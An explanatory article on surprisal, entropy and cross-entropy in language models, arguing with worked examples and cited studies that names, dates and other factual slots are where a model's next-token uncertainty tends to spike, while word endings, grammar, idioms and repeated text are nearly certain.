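# Why names, dates and facts are the hardest words for a language model to predict

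## Measuring how predictable each word is

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, groups of digits or punctuation marks, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The small open model OLMo 2 1B has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) reports that OLMo's tokens cover an average of 4.79 characters of English web text. Given the text so far, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities sum to 1 and together form the next-token distribution. A chatbot writes by picking a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and computing the distribution again.

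The distribution changes sharply from one token to the next. After "once upon a", nearly all the probability is on a single word, while after "she was born in" it is spread over many places and years. Names, dates and other specific facts often come where the probability is spread out, and they are also the words that a reader of generated text has most reason to check. Researchers measure this spread with quantities from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon of Bell Labs set out in 1948.

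The example sentence "The treaty was signed in Lisbon in 1871, and the rest is history" contains a place, a date and an idiom. The probabilities in the table are illustrative and did not come from a model. The last column converts each one to its surprisal, measured in bits.

| Token | Illustrative probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.06 | 4.06 |
| treaty | 0.0005 | 10.97 |
| was | 0.2 | 2.32 |
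| signed | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| in | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| Lisbon | 0.004 | 7.97 |
| in | 0.3 | 1.74 |
| 18 | 0.2 | 2.32 |
| 71 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| , | 0.3 | 1.74 |
| and | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| the | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| rest | 0.03 | 5.06 |
| is | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| history | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.15 |

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came:

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 q(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

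Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $q$ is the model's probability distribution. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, a token with probability one half has 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. "Lisbon", with a probability of 0.004, has a surprisal of about 8 bits, so it is roughly as improbable as eight heads in a row from a fair coin.

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) explicitly warns that the word "surprisal" does not imply that the model feels anything. The paper gives the example "The capital of France is...", where a capable model gives "Paris" more probability than "Tokyo". It cautions that the model may have learned only that "Paris" ends such statements more often. This caveat applies to everything built on these probabilities, because they are forecasts about text and track the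 truth only as far as the text does.

The sixteen surprisals add up to 51.9 bits, and three tokens ("treaty", "Lisbon" and "71") account for half of that. Each of the three is a spike, a position whose surprisal is far above its neighbours'. "Lisbon" and "71" are in factual slots, positions where the sentence needs a particular value such as a year, place, name or quantity. "Treaty" has the highest surprisal in the table but is not in a factual slot. It introduces the topic, which could have been almost anything after a bare "The". In the idiom, "rest" has a surprisal of 5 bits because many clauses could follow "and the", while "is history" adds only 0.28 bits for both words together.

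The year takes up two rows because the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, often splits four-digit numbers, and does so unevenly. (The split also affects how the model processes dates. In the experiments of *Date Fragments* (2025), the smallest model needed half its layers to reliably recognise two versions of the same date as equivalent.) Surprisals add where probabilities multiply, so the two pieces of 1871 total 8.97 bits. If the tokenizer kept the year whole and its overall probability were still 0.002, there would be a single spike of that height. Anyone comparing spikes across models therefore has to add up the surprisals of each word's pieces first.

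### Entropy

Surprisal needs to know which token came. Entropy does not. It is the average surprisal at a position, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and one can compute it before the next token arrives:

$$H(q) = -\sum_{w} q(w)\,\log_2 q(w)$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, explain the entropy formula with a race between eight horses. If the horses are equally likely to win, the entropy is 3 bits. If their chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four, it falls to 2 bits, because a few horses have most of the probability. A model that spread its probability evenly over OLMo's 100,278 tokens would have an entropy of 16.6 bits, the maximum for a vocabulary of that size.

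Entropy and surprisal can differ widely, as they do in the uneven race. The entropy is 2 bits whoever wins, but the surprisal is 1 bit if the favourite wins and 6 bits if one of the four outsiders does. The same thing happens in prose. If the example had ended "and the rest is geography", the entropy before the last word would still have been low, but the surprisal of "geography" would have been very high. Conversely, a position can have high entropy and still produce a modest surprisal if the writer happens to choose the most likely word.

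Over a long text, average surprisal and average entropy tend to converge, at least for a good model. Scheibner and colleagues computed both for four models on English web pages. For three of the models, the averages agreed closely once the model had a long stretch of preceding text. For the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the entropy was systematically lower than the surprisal, so its distributions were on average narrower than its success at predicting the text justified.

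### Averages over a whole text

The average surprisal of a model on text from some source, such as human writing, is its cross-entropy on that text:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} -\log_2 q(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

The average surprisal for the treaty sentence is 51.9 divided by 16, or 3.24 bits per token. Pretraining minimises this average, as Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*. Training computes the model's average surprisal on a sequence and adjusts the weights to lower it. Greene's title refers to compression because surprisal is also the minimum number of bits an encoder needs to store a token so that anyone with the same model can recover it, so a better predictor is a better compressor.

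Most machine-learning software uses natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One nat is 1.443 bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits, which converts the same average into a number of equally likely choices. The treaty sentence has a perplexity of 9.5, as if the model had been choosing among nine or ten equally likely options at every step. Jurafsky and Martin, in their chapter *N-gram Language Models*, give an example with a vocabulary of three words, red, green and blue. A model that treats the three as equally likely has a perplexity of 3 on any text made from them. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue". They also compare models on 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. A model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962 (9.9 bits per word),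 one that used the preceding word had 170 (7.4 bits), and one that used the preceding two words had 109 (6.8 bits).

No token in the treaty sentence was close to a choice among nine or ten options. "Treaty" had a probability of 1 in 2,000, and "history" was almost certain. A single average cannot distinguish a text of uniform, moderate difficulty from one with a few very hard tokens among long runs of easy ones, so it is the wrong measure for questions about names and dates.

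The average also depends on the tokenizer. Merging "18" and "71" into one token would raise the example's average from 3.24 to 3.46 bits, and its perplexity from 9.5 to 11, even though the model predicted the sentence equally well. To avoid this, Greene counts bits per byte of raw text (a byte is one plain English character, 8 bits uncompressed). The open model Qwen3-14B needed 0.60 bits per byte for English news articles from 2026, which appeared after the model's release, while the compression program gzip needed 3.03. The 0.60 figure excludes the model, which a decoder would also need and which is far larger than the articles. The result varies a good deal with the kind of text, and was 0.56 for a papal encyclical and 1.87 for *Finnegans Wake*.

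Cross-entropy is used to train models, and lately it has also become a public measure of them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures on held-out code and argued that developers should report the measure so that they can compare models and set shared safety standards. The chart uses "log-perplexity", which is the cross-entropy loss in natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

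### The source's share and the model's share

How low can the number go? Write $p$ for the source, meaning the probabilities with which writers actually continue a given text. Then

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The left side is the cross-entropy. $H(p)$ is the entropy of the source, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the source's. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes the divergence as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode text from $p$ with a code built for $q$.

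*TRACER* (2026), a paper on risk in AI agents, gives the proof token by token. For each token, $-\log q$ equals $-\log p$ plus $\log(p/q)$. Averaged over the tokens that the source produces, the first term is the source's entropy, $H(p)$, and the second is the divergence. The divergence is never negative, so no model's average $-\log q$ can be below $H(p)$. But $\log(p/q)$ is negative for any single token to which the model gave more probability than the source did.

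Here is what the two terms mean at one position. Suppose that, of all the writers who get as far as "The treaty was signed in", half go on with "Lisbon" and half with "Madrid". The source entropy is 1 bit, and no amount of training would remove it. Now suppose that a model gives each city a probability of 1/4 and strews the remaining half over other places. Its average surprisal is 2 bits, one of them due to the writers and one to the model's poor odds. Earlier text can shift the balance. If the previous paragraph had named the treaty, nearly every informed writer would put the same city, the source entropy would drop to about zero, and whatever surprisal was left would be the model's own. (The literature calls the model's share epistemic and the source's share aleatoric, roughly missing knowledge against open choice.)

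But nobody knows $p$. Each human text supplies only one continuation of each passage, so researchers can't tell which term a surprisal of 2 bits came from. They can still rank models, because the source entropy is the same for all of them. Of two models tested on the same text, cut into the same tokens, the one with the lower cross-entropy is closer to the source.

### Reading and writing

So far the model has only scored words that someone else chose. When a model reads human text, a spike in surprisal depends on both the word the person wrote and the probability the model gave it.

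When the model writes, it picks token $w$ from its distribution with probability $q(w)$. That token has surprisal $-\log_2 q(w)$, so the average surprisal over possible draws is $-\sum_w q(w)\log_2 q(w)$, which is the entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) rely on this equality in *From Simulation to Enaction* when they measure how much a token departs from expectation. The equality assumes that the program samples from the distribution unchanged. If the program always takes the most probable token, the surprisal can never exceed the entropy, because that token has the lowest surprisal and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member.

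When a model generates the text, it is also the source in the identity above, so the divergence is zero. Suppose a treaty dates from 1872, but the model puts 95% of its probability on 1871. Its surprisal spikes at the year when it reads a correct history book, but when it writes its own account, it most likely prints 1871 with hardly any surprisal.

Entropy measurements also depend on whether a person or the model wrote the text, so a figure means little without that information. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), Cao, Valiant and Liang had base models (models trained only to predict text) continue Wikipedia passages, short stories and programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the models' entropy at each step with their surprisal on what people had written. Surprisal on the human text stayed level or fell slightly, while entropy on the models' own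 text was much higher and kept rising. Cao and colleagues attributed the rise to accumulating errors, because each slightly odd token becomes part of the context for the next. Models tuned to act as assistants can instead have lower entropy on their own text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Asvin G. and Lindsey found a median entropy of 0.03 bits on its own chat answers and 2.5 bits on web text.

### Shannon's guessing game

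Long before language models could score text, Shannon used human guesses to measure how predictable it was. In his 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, a subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with the space counted as a 27th letter. In the first version, the subject had one guess per letter before learning the right answer, and got 89 of 129 letters right (69%). In the second, the subject kept guessing until each letter was found. Of 102 letters, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five.

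Shannon noticed that an identical twin of the subject, who made the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the whole passage from the recorded numbers of tries. Greene's compression scheme works the same way, with a model in place of the person.

A count of guesses reveals the order of a person's expectations but not their sizes, so it gives limits on the entropy and no exact value. If $r_i$ is the share of letters found on the $i$-th guess, and $F$ is the entropy per letter given the preceding text, then

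$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(r_i - r_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} r_i \log_2 r_i$$

When Shannon's subject knew the 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right in 80 cases out of 100, and the lower and upper limits on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. With no preceding letters, the limits were 3.19 and 4.03. The lower limit strictly holds only for a perfect guesser, but Shannon's rough calculations suggested that it was loose enough to allow for imperfect human guesses.

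A language model gives a probability for every possible continuation, so Scheibner and colleagues could estimate entropy without Shannon's guess counts. With 100 characters of context, their models' estimates fell within Shannon's limits. Shannon had thought entropy levelled off at about that point, but in the models it kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters of web text.

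Shannon found that errors in his guessing games clustered at the start of words and syllables, because the text can still go many ways from there. The first passage began "The room was not very light", and the subject missed the R, O and O of "room" before getting the M. The subject also missed the first three letters of "oblong" and "reading", then guessed the rest of each word without error. In the second game, the R of "reverse" took fifteen guesses and the V seventeen, but the E, R and S after the V took one each. Neither printed passage contains a name or a date, so we can't tell from them whether those are harder to guess than an ordinary noun like "room".

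## Where uncertainty falls in a text

With a language model, researchers can count how many positions in a text are uncertain and look at which ones they are.

### Most tokens are nearly certain

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Qwen3-8B problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They recorded the entropy at more than a million tokens of its written reasoning. Entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 at 20%. The paper does not state the base of its logarithm, but if it is e, as is usual, the two thresholds are 0.014 and 0.97 bits.

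These thresholds are easier to grasp as odds. At an entropy below 0.014 bits, the favourite token has a probability of more than 99.8%. An entropy of 0.97 bits is what a choice between two tokens has when the odds are 60 to 40. So for half of its reasoning the model had practically one way to go on, and only one position in five was more open than a 60–40 choice. (If the logarithm is base 2 after all, the distribution is slightly more lopsided still.)

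Qwen3-8B wrote that text itself, but Scheibner and colleagues looked at the same distribution on text written by people, using tens of thousands of long web pages and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. As the context grew, a separate peak near zero entropy emerged from the main hump, and the hump shifted slowly toward lower values. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average entropy. The results were similar for all the kinds of text they tried and for all four models, which were small by current standards, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

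Scheibner and colleagues found that the number of near-certain tokens grew only once the model had much of the document as context. They saw no sign of this at short context lengths, where spelling and grammar might be expected to make some tokens nearly certain, since a few letters are often enough to finish a word. When they tracked one model during training, its predictions from short contexts were close to their final quality early on, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly.

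The distribution of surprisal has no hump. Toward high values it falls nearly exponentially, so each additional bit cuts the number of tokens by roughly the same factor. No natural boundary separates ordinary tokens from spikes, so researchers draw the line where it suits their purpose. The studies of reasoning text put it at the top 30%, 20% or 0.5% of tokens by entropy.

Uncertainty also depends on the kind of text. OLMo 2 1B needed clearly more bits per character for poems than for web pages or Wikipedia, and additional context seemed to stop helping with the poems at some point but kept helping with the other two. In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) choose training examples by adding up the entropy of each one's most uncertain 0.5% of tokens. They caution that the method may work less well for open-ended writing, where they say uncertainty is spread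 evenly. So the split that Qwen3-8B showed on competition mathematics may not hold for a short story.

### Connectives, forks and openings

Which tokens are in the uncertain fifth? Wang, Yu and colleagues averaged the entropy for every token that appeared more than 100 times in the reasoning, then compared the 100 highest with the 100 lowest. The high group contained words that link one step to the next:

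- "wait", "however" and "unless", which mark a contrast or a change of course
- "thus" and "also", which carry an argument forward
- "since" and "because", which give a reason
- "suppose", "assume", "given" and "define", which set up a condition

The low-entropy group was mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. None of the high-entropy examples is a name or a date, but solutions to competition problems contain few names or dates.

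A high average uncertainty for "however" means that when the model wrote the word, it often gave substantial probability to other continuations too, though "however" can be nearly certain in other contexts.

Wang, Yu and colleagues call these positions forks because they think the choice made there sends the reasoning down one path or another. They tested this by varying the sampling temperature separately for positions above and below the 0.672 threshold. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution from which the program draws a token, and a higher one flattens it. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense.

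They then ran reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to whether its answers are right, using only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. Qwen3-32B trained this way scored 56.7% on the 2025 AIME problems, against 45.6% when trained on all tokens. Training on only the other 80% led to a marked decline in performance. In a related run with Qwen3-14B, 86.67% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy after training had also been in the top fifth for the base model. At least in this setting, pretraining mostly determines where a model is uncertain.

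These results show that the uncertain fifth matters for getting the right answer, but later work suggests that most tokens in it are not decisions about how to solve the problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, identified planning tokens by their function. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They were looking for phrases such as "Let's try a different approach", and counted every token in such a phrase as planning.

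Most planning tokens were in the top 30% by entropy, as we would expect if they marked forks. But fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute much of the rest to variation in phrasing or calculation that doesn't change the overall route. The 10% figure is probably too low, because they describe their phrase list as precise but not exhaustive. Even if the true share were three times as large, though, most high-entropy tokens would not be planning tokens. Their explanation for the other tokens is less certain, because it rests largely on a worked example with the tokens coloured in.

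Uncertainty also depends on position in the document. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) found that the uncertainty of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell sharply at the beginning of documents and then levelled off. The uncertainty of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, tended to rise. A trigram model cannot use anything further back, so earlier clues to the document's subject don't improve its predictions.

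There is little direct evidence that uncertainty spikes at the start of a sentence, though it seems likely because a new sentence can go almost anywhere and often begins with a word such as "however", "suppose" or "wait". *The distribution of information content in English sentences* (2016) calculated entropy for each position in a sentence from the words that occur there, ignoring the words that came before. The first position had lower entropy than the middle of the sentence, because common words dominate it, and the final position had the highest.

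That measure leaves out the context, which a language model has. The 2016 researchers pointed out that if the uncertainty remaining after context is the same throughout a sentence, context must help least at the first word. Openings could therefore still be relatively uncertain for a model, but this calculation can't show that they are. The uncertainty may also fall on the second word instead of the first. In the treaty sentence, for example, the invented probabilities gave "The" 4 bits and "treaty" 11.

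### Words, punctuation and digits

The largest breakdown of entropy by kind of token comes from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. They collected 6.6 billion tokens by running five open models on AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They sorted the tokens by the characters they contain and computed entropy over the 20 most probable candidates at each position, which slightly understates the full entropy. The table gives the average for each kind of token in bits, along with the models that had the lowest and highest entropy.

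| Kind of token | Tokens (billions) | Average of five models | Gemma 4 26B (lowest) | GPT-OSS-20B (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pieces | 2.76 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| Punctuation and formatting | 1.54 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Mathematical symbols and variables | 1.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Digits | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The four kinds came in the same order for all five models. Digits were the most certain, with less than a tenth of the entropy of words, probably because most digits in a worked solution repeat a number from the question or follow from the arithmetic on the line before. The table groups all digits together, so a year in a biography would be counted with the 7 in an equation. Mathematics and science questions also contain few years. The results therefore show that numbers are not always uncertain, but they don't show how uncertain dates are.

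Zhou and colleagues also found that most of a word's uncertainty comes at its start, as Shannon had found with letters. When the tokenizer split a word in two, the first piece averaged 0.65 bits and the second 0.07. For words in three pieces, the averages were 0.79, 0.12 and 0.05. These averages cover whole responses, where most words follow a long context, so they are consistent with the finding that spelling produces no peak of certainty at short context lengths.

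Names, like long words, become easier to predict once they have begun. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) used surprisal from models of several sizes to predict how long people take to read each word. Names were a major source of error because the larger models gave them such low surprisal that the predicted reading times were too short. The paper attributes this to the strong dependence between the parts of a name, which makes "Presley" easy to predict after "Elvis". An average over all the tokens in names therefore understates how hard it is to predict which name will appear.

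Counting only the first token has the opposite fault, because it leaves out any uncertainty in the later ones. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, estimated the entropy of whole words by drawing 512 complete words from GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, at each position in ten stories. For the ten most common parts of speech, whole-word entropy was consistently higher than first-token entropy. The gap was proportionally larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, which are usually a single token. Comparing nouns with words like "of" by their first tokens alone will therefore understate the difference. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, argue that researchers should state which unit they are measuring and treat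 how the tokenizer splits text as an implementation detail.

### Names, dates and quantities

No one seems to have systematically measured surprisal or entropy for people, places, dates and quantities in models from 2025 and 2026. The evidence that either one spikes at these words is indirect, comes from older and smaller models, or consists of examples.

Some of the uncertainty in a text falls on broad classes of words. In *Larger-Context Language Modelling* (2015), researchers gave a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, additional preceding sentences and measured perplexity by part of speech on film reviews, BBC news and the Penn Treebank. The words that became more predictable were nouns, adjectives and verbs, which depend on what a text is about. Nouns and adjectives improved the most.

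Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained two copies of a 287-million-parameter model on equal amounts of news and tested both on articles from 2018 and 2019. The first copy's training text stopped in September 2017, while the second copy's included other articles from the test years. The out-of-date copy did worse overall, and it fell behind fastest on proper nouns and numbers. It did badly on political names such as Bolsonaro, Pompeo and Khashoggi, whose prominence or position had changed after its training text ended. The comparison identifies the words whose predictions worsen most when training is out of date, which need not be the words with the highest surprisal.

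The same experiment included 287 words that had become common only in the test period, among them "Ardern" and "Novichok". The out-of-date model's average surprisal was 6.8 bits for these words, compared with 4.5 bits for all words. At their first mention in an article it was 9.4 bits. At the second mention it was 6.2 bits if the first was still within the model's context, and 11.4 bits if it was not. So a new name has high surprisal mainly when it first appears, or when its earlier mention is outside the model's context.

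Code shows more clearly how much a value's predictability depends on where it comes from. *Perplexed* (Cooper and Scholak, 2024) measured the surprisal of SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter code model, on Python files from GitHub. In calls to functions from outside the project, variable names passed as arguments averaged 0.28 bits, whole numbers 0.74, decimals 1.27, text strings 1.64 and comments 2.16. A variable name has usually appeared earlier in the file, but a number or piece of text often has not. The paper also found that rarer tokens tended to have higher surprisal, though the correlation was moderate (about −0.32).

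*HalluEntity* (2025), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, comes closest to measuring uncertainty by entity type. It tested detectors that flag tokens with high uncertainty, and broke down their false alarms and misses by type of entity. One detector, Focus, starts from a score that adds together a token's likelihood and entropy scores. It had a high rate of false alarms on named entities because that score was often high for names whether or not they were wrong. This supports the view that uncertainty often spikes at names in generated text. But false-alarm rates can't show how much higher the entropy of a typical date or surname is than that of the words around it.

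Factual slots are one of several places in a text where a model's uncertainty spikes. Others include connectives, the start of a document, the first mention of a topic and places where the same thing can be put in many ways. Factual slots differ in what a wrong choice does to the text. If a model writes "however" where "but" was about as probable, the reader loses nothing. A bad connective can send a mathematical argument toward a wrong answer, but the connective itself states no fact. If the model writes that a treaty signed in Lisbon was signed in Madrid, the sentence is false but just as fluent.

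## Why word endings, grammar, idioms and repetitions are nearly certain

Names and dates stand out partly because so much of the text around them is easy to predict. In Qwen3-8B's mathematical reasoning, for example, half the tokens were almost certain. A token can be that predictable because it finishes a word, grammar leaves few options, it belongs to a set phrase, or the text is repeating itself.

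### Word endings

The effect is easiest to see in a model that works with bytes (usually single characters in English text) instead of tokens, such as the one in *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024). Running a large network at every byte would take too much computation, so a small language model first estimates the entropy of each next byte, and the large network runs again only where that entropy crosses a threshold. Pagnoni and colleagues argue that most word endings don't need the large network, because they are much easier to predict than, say, the first word of a new sentence.

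They illustrate this with the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?" The first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but few answers begin with M, so the rest of "Mozart" is easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Mozart a probability of 0.5, Beethoven and Haydn 0.2 each, and Mahler 0.1. The M then has a probability of 0.6 and a surprisal of 0.74 bits. After the M, only Mozart and Mahler are possible, so the O adds 0.26 bits and the last four letters add nothing. The first letter therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the name's total surprisal of 1 bit.

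Most tokenizers keep common words whole, so in an ordinary model this kind of certainty mainly affects longer and rarer words. It would explain why the later pieces of split words had so little entropy in the data Zhou and colleagues collected. Some endings are still uncertain, because "treat" can become "treaty" or "treatment", and a model has to choose between them from the context.

### Grammar and fixed prepositions

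Grammar limits which tokens can come next. If the context leaves only $k$ possible tokens, the entropy is at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which it reaches only when all of them are equally likely. If a closing bracket is the only legal continuation, $k$ is 1 and the entropy is zero. Agreement usually leaves more than one option. After "The keys to the cabinet", a writer who wants a form of "be" can choose "are" or "were" but not "is" or "was", because the subject is plural. The tense is still open, so up to 1 bit remains.

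Prepositions are often just as restricted, but a model has to learn which one each word takes because no general rule determines it. For example, people depend *on* something and draw a distinction *between* two things. Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) argue in *SuperBPE* that these prepositions are very easy to predict once a model has learned them, because they carry little meaning and hardly vary in context. They give the same explanation for set phrases such as "by accident" and "in the long run".

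Liu and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters, one with a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token and one with a conventional tokenizer, and compared the surprisal of each token on a large sample of text. The averages were almost the same, at 0.7482 and 0.7465 bits per byte, but the model with multi-word tokens had fewer tokens with very low surprisal and fewer with very high surprisal. They traced the missing low-surprisal tokens to a few extremely common words. "The", "of" and "to" appeared as separate tokens about ten times as often under the conventional tokenizer. So a good part of the near-certainty in ordinary measurements comes from such words, and the amount depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. The explanation for set phrases is less secure, because it rests on reading through lists of merged tokens.

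A rule of grammar makes a token certain only if the model has learned to apply it. The conventional 8-billion-parameter model got only 15.9% of problems right on Dyck Languages, a test that asks for the closing brackets of a nested sequence. Each answer follows from the brackets already open, but the model has to keep track of them. When Scheibner and colleagues measured English, their models agreed closely with thousands of characters of context but disagreed a good deal with fewer than 100, where spelling and grammar should help most. They suggest that a model can compress long texts well and still miss some of that structure.

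Low entropy can also be misleading when grammar fixes the type of the next item but not its value. *Byte Latent Transformer*'s method has this problem with arithmetic. After an equals sign, the next byte is almost always a digit, so the small model's entropy is at most about $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, however hard the sum is. *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026) found that when the budget for running the large network is tight, the entropy rule therefore skips many of the values that the model has to compute. In the same prose texts, the rule picked out 75.5% of the values that followed a plain space and none of those that followed a dollar sign. Replacing "=" with "is" before each value raised the share of values it picked out from 18.9% to 65.7%, although the arithmetic was the same.

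### Idioms

Neither grammar nor the meaning of the other words explains why "play it by" ends with "ear", so a model can complete the phrase only if it has seen it before. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses idioms like this one to study how models recall what they have memorised.

In one study, researchers collected 814 English idioms of at least four words and asked models to predict the last word from the rest. They left out idioms that a model could finish by guessing from a few of the words, such as "It's raining cats and", where "cats" already suggests "dogs". They counted an idiom as memorised if the model's top prediction was right. GPT-2 medium had memorised 364 of them (44.7%) and GPT-2 large 392 (48.2%). These are old, small models, and both got more than half of the idioms wrong.

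Haviv and colleagues then examined how the prediction forms inside the model. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes each position in the text through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final step converts the last hidden state into probabilities. The researchers applied that final step after every layer to get provisional probabilities at each stage.

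For memorised idioms, the process had two phases:

1. In the early layers, the right word climbed from a rank in the thousands to the top of the list, while its probability stayed low. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the climb lasted until about layer 20, and the probability was still below 0.1.
2. In the later layers, the word kept its place and its probability rose steeply, to more than 0.6 on average.

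In ordinary Wikipedia text, and in idioms the model had not memorised, the two phases were much less distinct, and the top prediction's final probability was about 0.2. A token with probability 0.6 has a surprisal of 0.74 bits, against 2.3 bits for one with probability 0.2. Even 0.6 is far below the 99.8% probability of the near-certain tokens in Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

Haviv and colleagues tested whether the early layers do the recalling by switching off parts of up to three neighbouring layers in GPT-2 medium, using 100 memorised idioms. Switching off parts of the first layers often changed the predicted word, and this effect shrank quickly over roughly the first ten layers. Switching off parts of the upper layers rarely changed the word and mostly just lowered its probability.

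They repeated the analysis with 17,855 simple factual statements, such as one that ends with the name of a politician's party. GPT-2 medium completed only 786 of them correctly (4.4%). Those 786 showed the same two phases, but the probability of the right answer reached 0.62 and then dropped to 0.21 in the last two layers. When the researchers checked 100 of the predictions by hand, 82 had more than one correct continuation among the top five. Unlike an idiom, which has only one proper ending, a true sentence can usually be finished in several ways, so a model can have a fact stored and still be unsure of the next word.

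*Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) estimated that the newer models it tested generally memorised more idioms in English, German and Chinese than in Korean, Arabic and Turkish. It also found that larger models may not memorise more idioms. The gap between languages may reflect how often each idiom appears in the training text. If so, how predictable an idiom is would depend partly on its language.

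Models can also become more certain when they reproduce whole passages from their training data. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, gave models the openings of texts from their training data and let them continue, always taking the most probable token. A model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, dropped suddenly at the start of its continuation when it went on to reproduce the original exactly, and jumped when it did not. Even a model with 12 billion parameters failed to reproduce most of the training passages exactly.

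### Repeated text

A model can predict a phrase that was not in its training text if the phrase appeared earlier in the text it is processing. Suppose an article mentions a village called Little Wexmoor and later uses the word "Little" again in a similar sentence. The model can look up what followed "Little" the first time and predict "Wexmoor".

Language models can predict repeated text by copying it from earlier in the passage, which researchers call induction. Attention heads do this by letting the computation at one position draw on earlier positions. Suppose the current token is A and an earlier passage contained A followed by B. An induction head gives most of its weight to B and raises the probability that B comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including names that were not in the model's training data, which is why a new name such as "Novichok" had much lower surprisal at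 its second mention in the news articles that Lazaridou and colleagues studied. A model also copies details that it has written itself, whether or not they are true.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the effect of repetition on GPT-2 small. They gave the model 100 passages of web text, each 100 tokens long and repeated once to make a sequence of 200. Average surprisal and entropy fell substantially during the second copy. The two copies were identical, so the improvement came from having the first copy to refer to.

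### Why models hold back some certainty

Repetition is good but not conclusive evidence for the next token. The second "Little" may introduce a different village, or a writer may quote a sentence and change the last word. Surprisal has no upper limit, so it penalises a confident wrong prediction heavily.

Suppose the repeated token comes next 95% of the time and there is only one alternative. A model that gives the repeated token a probability of 0.999 has a surprisal of almost zero when that token comes next and 10 bits when the alternative does, for an average of 0.50 bits. A model that gives it 0.95 has a surprisal of 0.07 bits in the first case and 4.3 bits in the second, for an average of 0.29 bits. Training minimises the average, so it favours the second model, whose surprisal is slightly higher on most tokens but much lower on the few where the alternative comes next.

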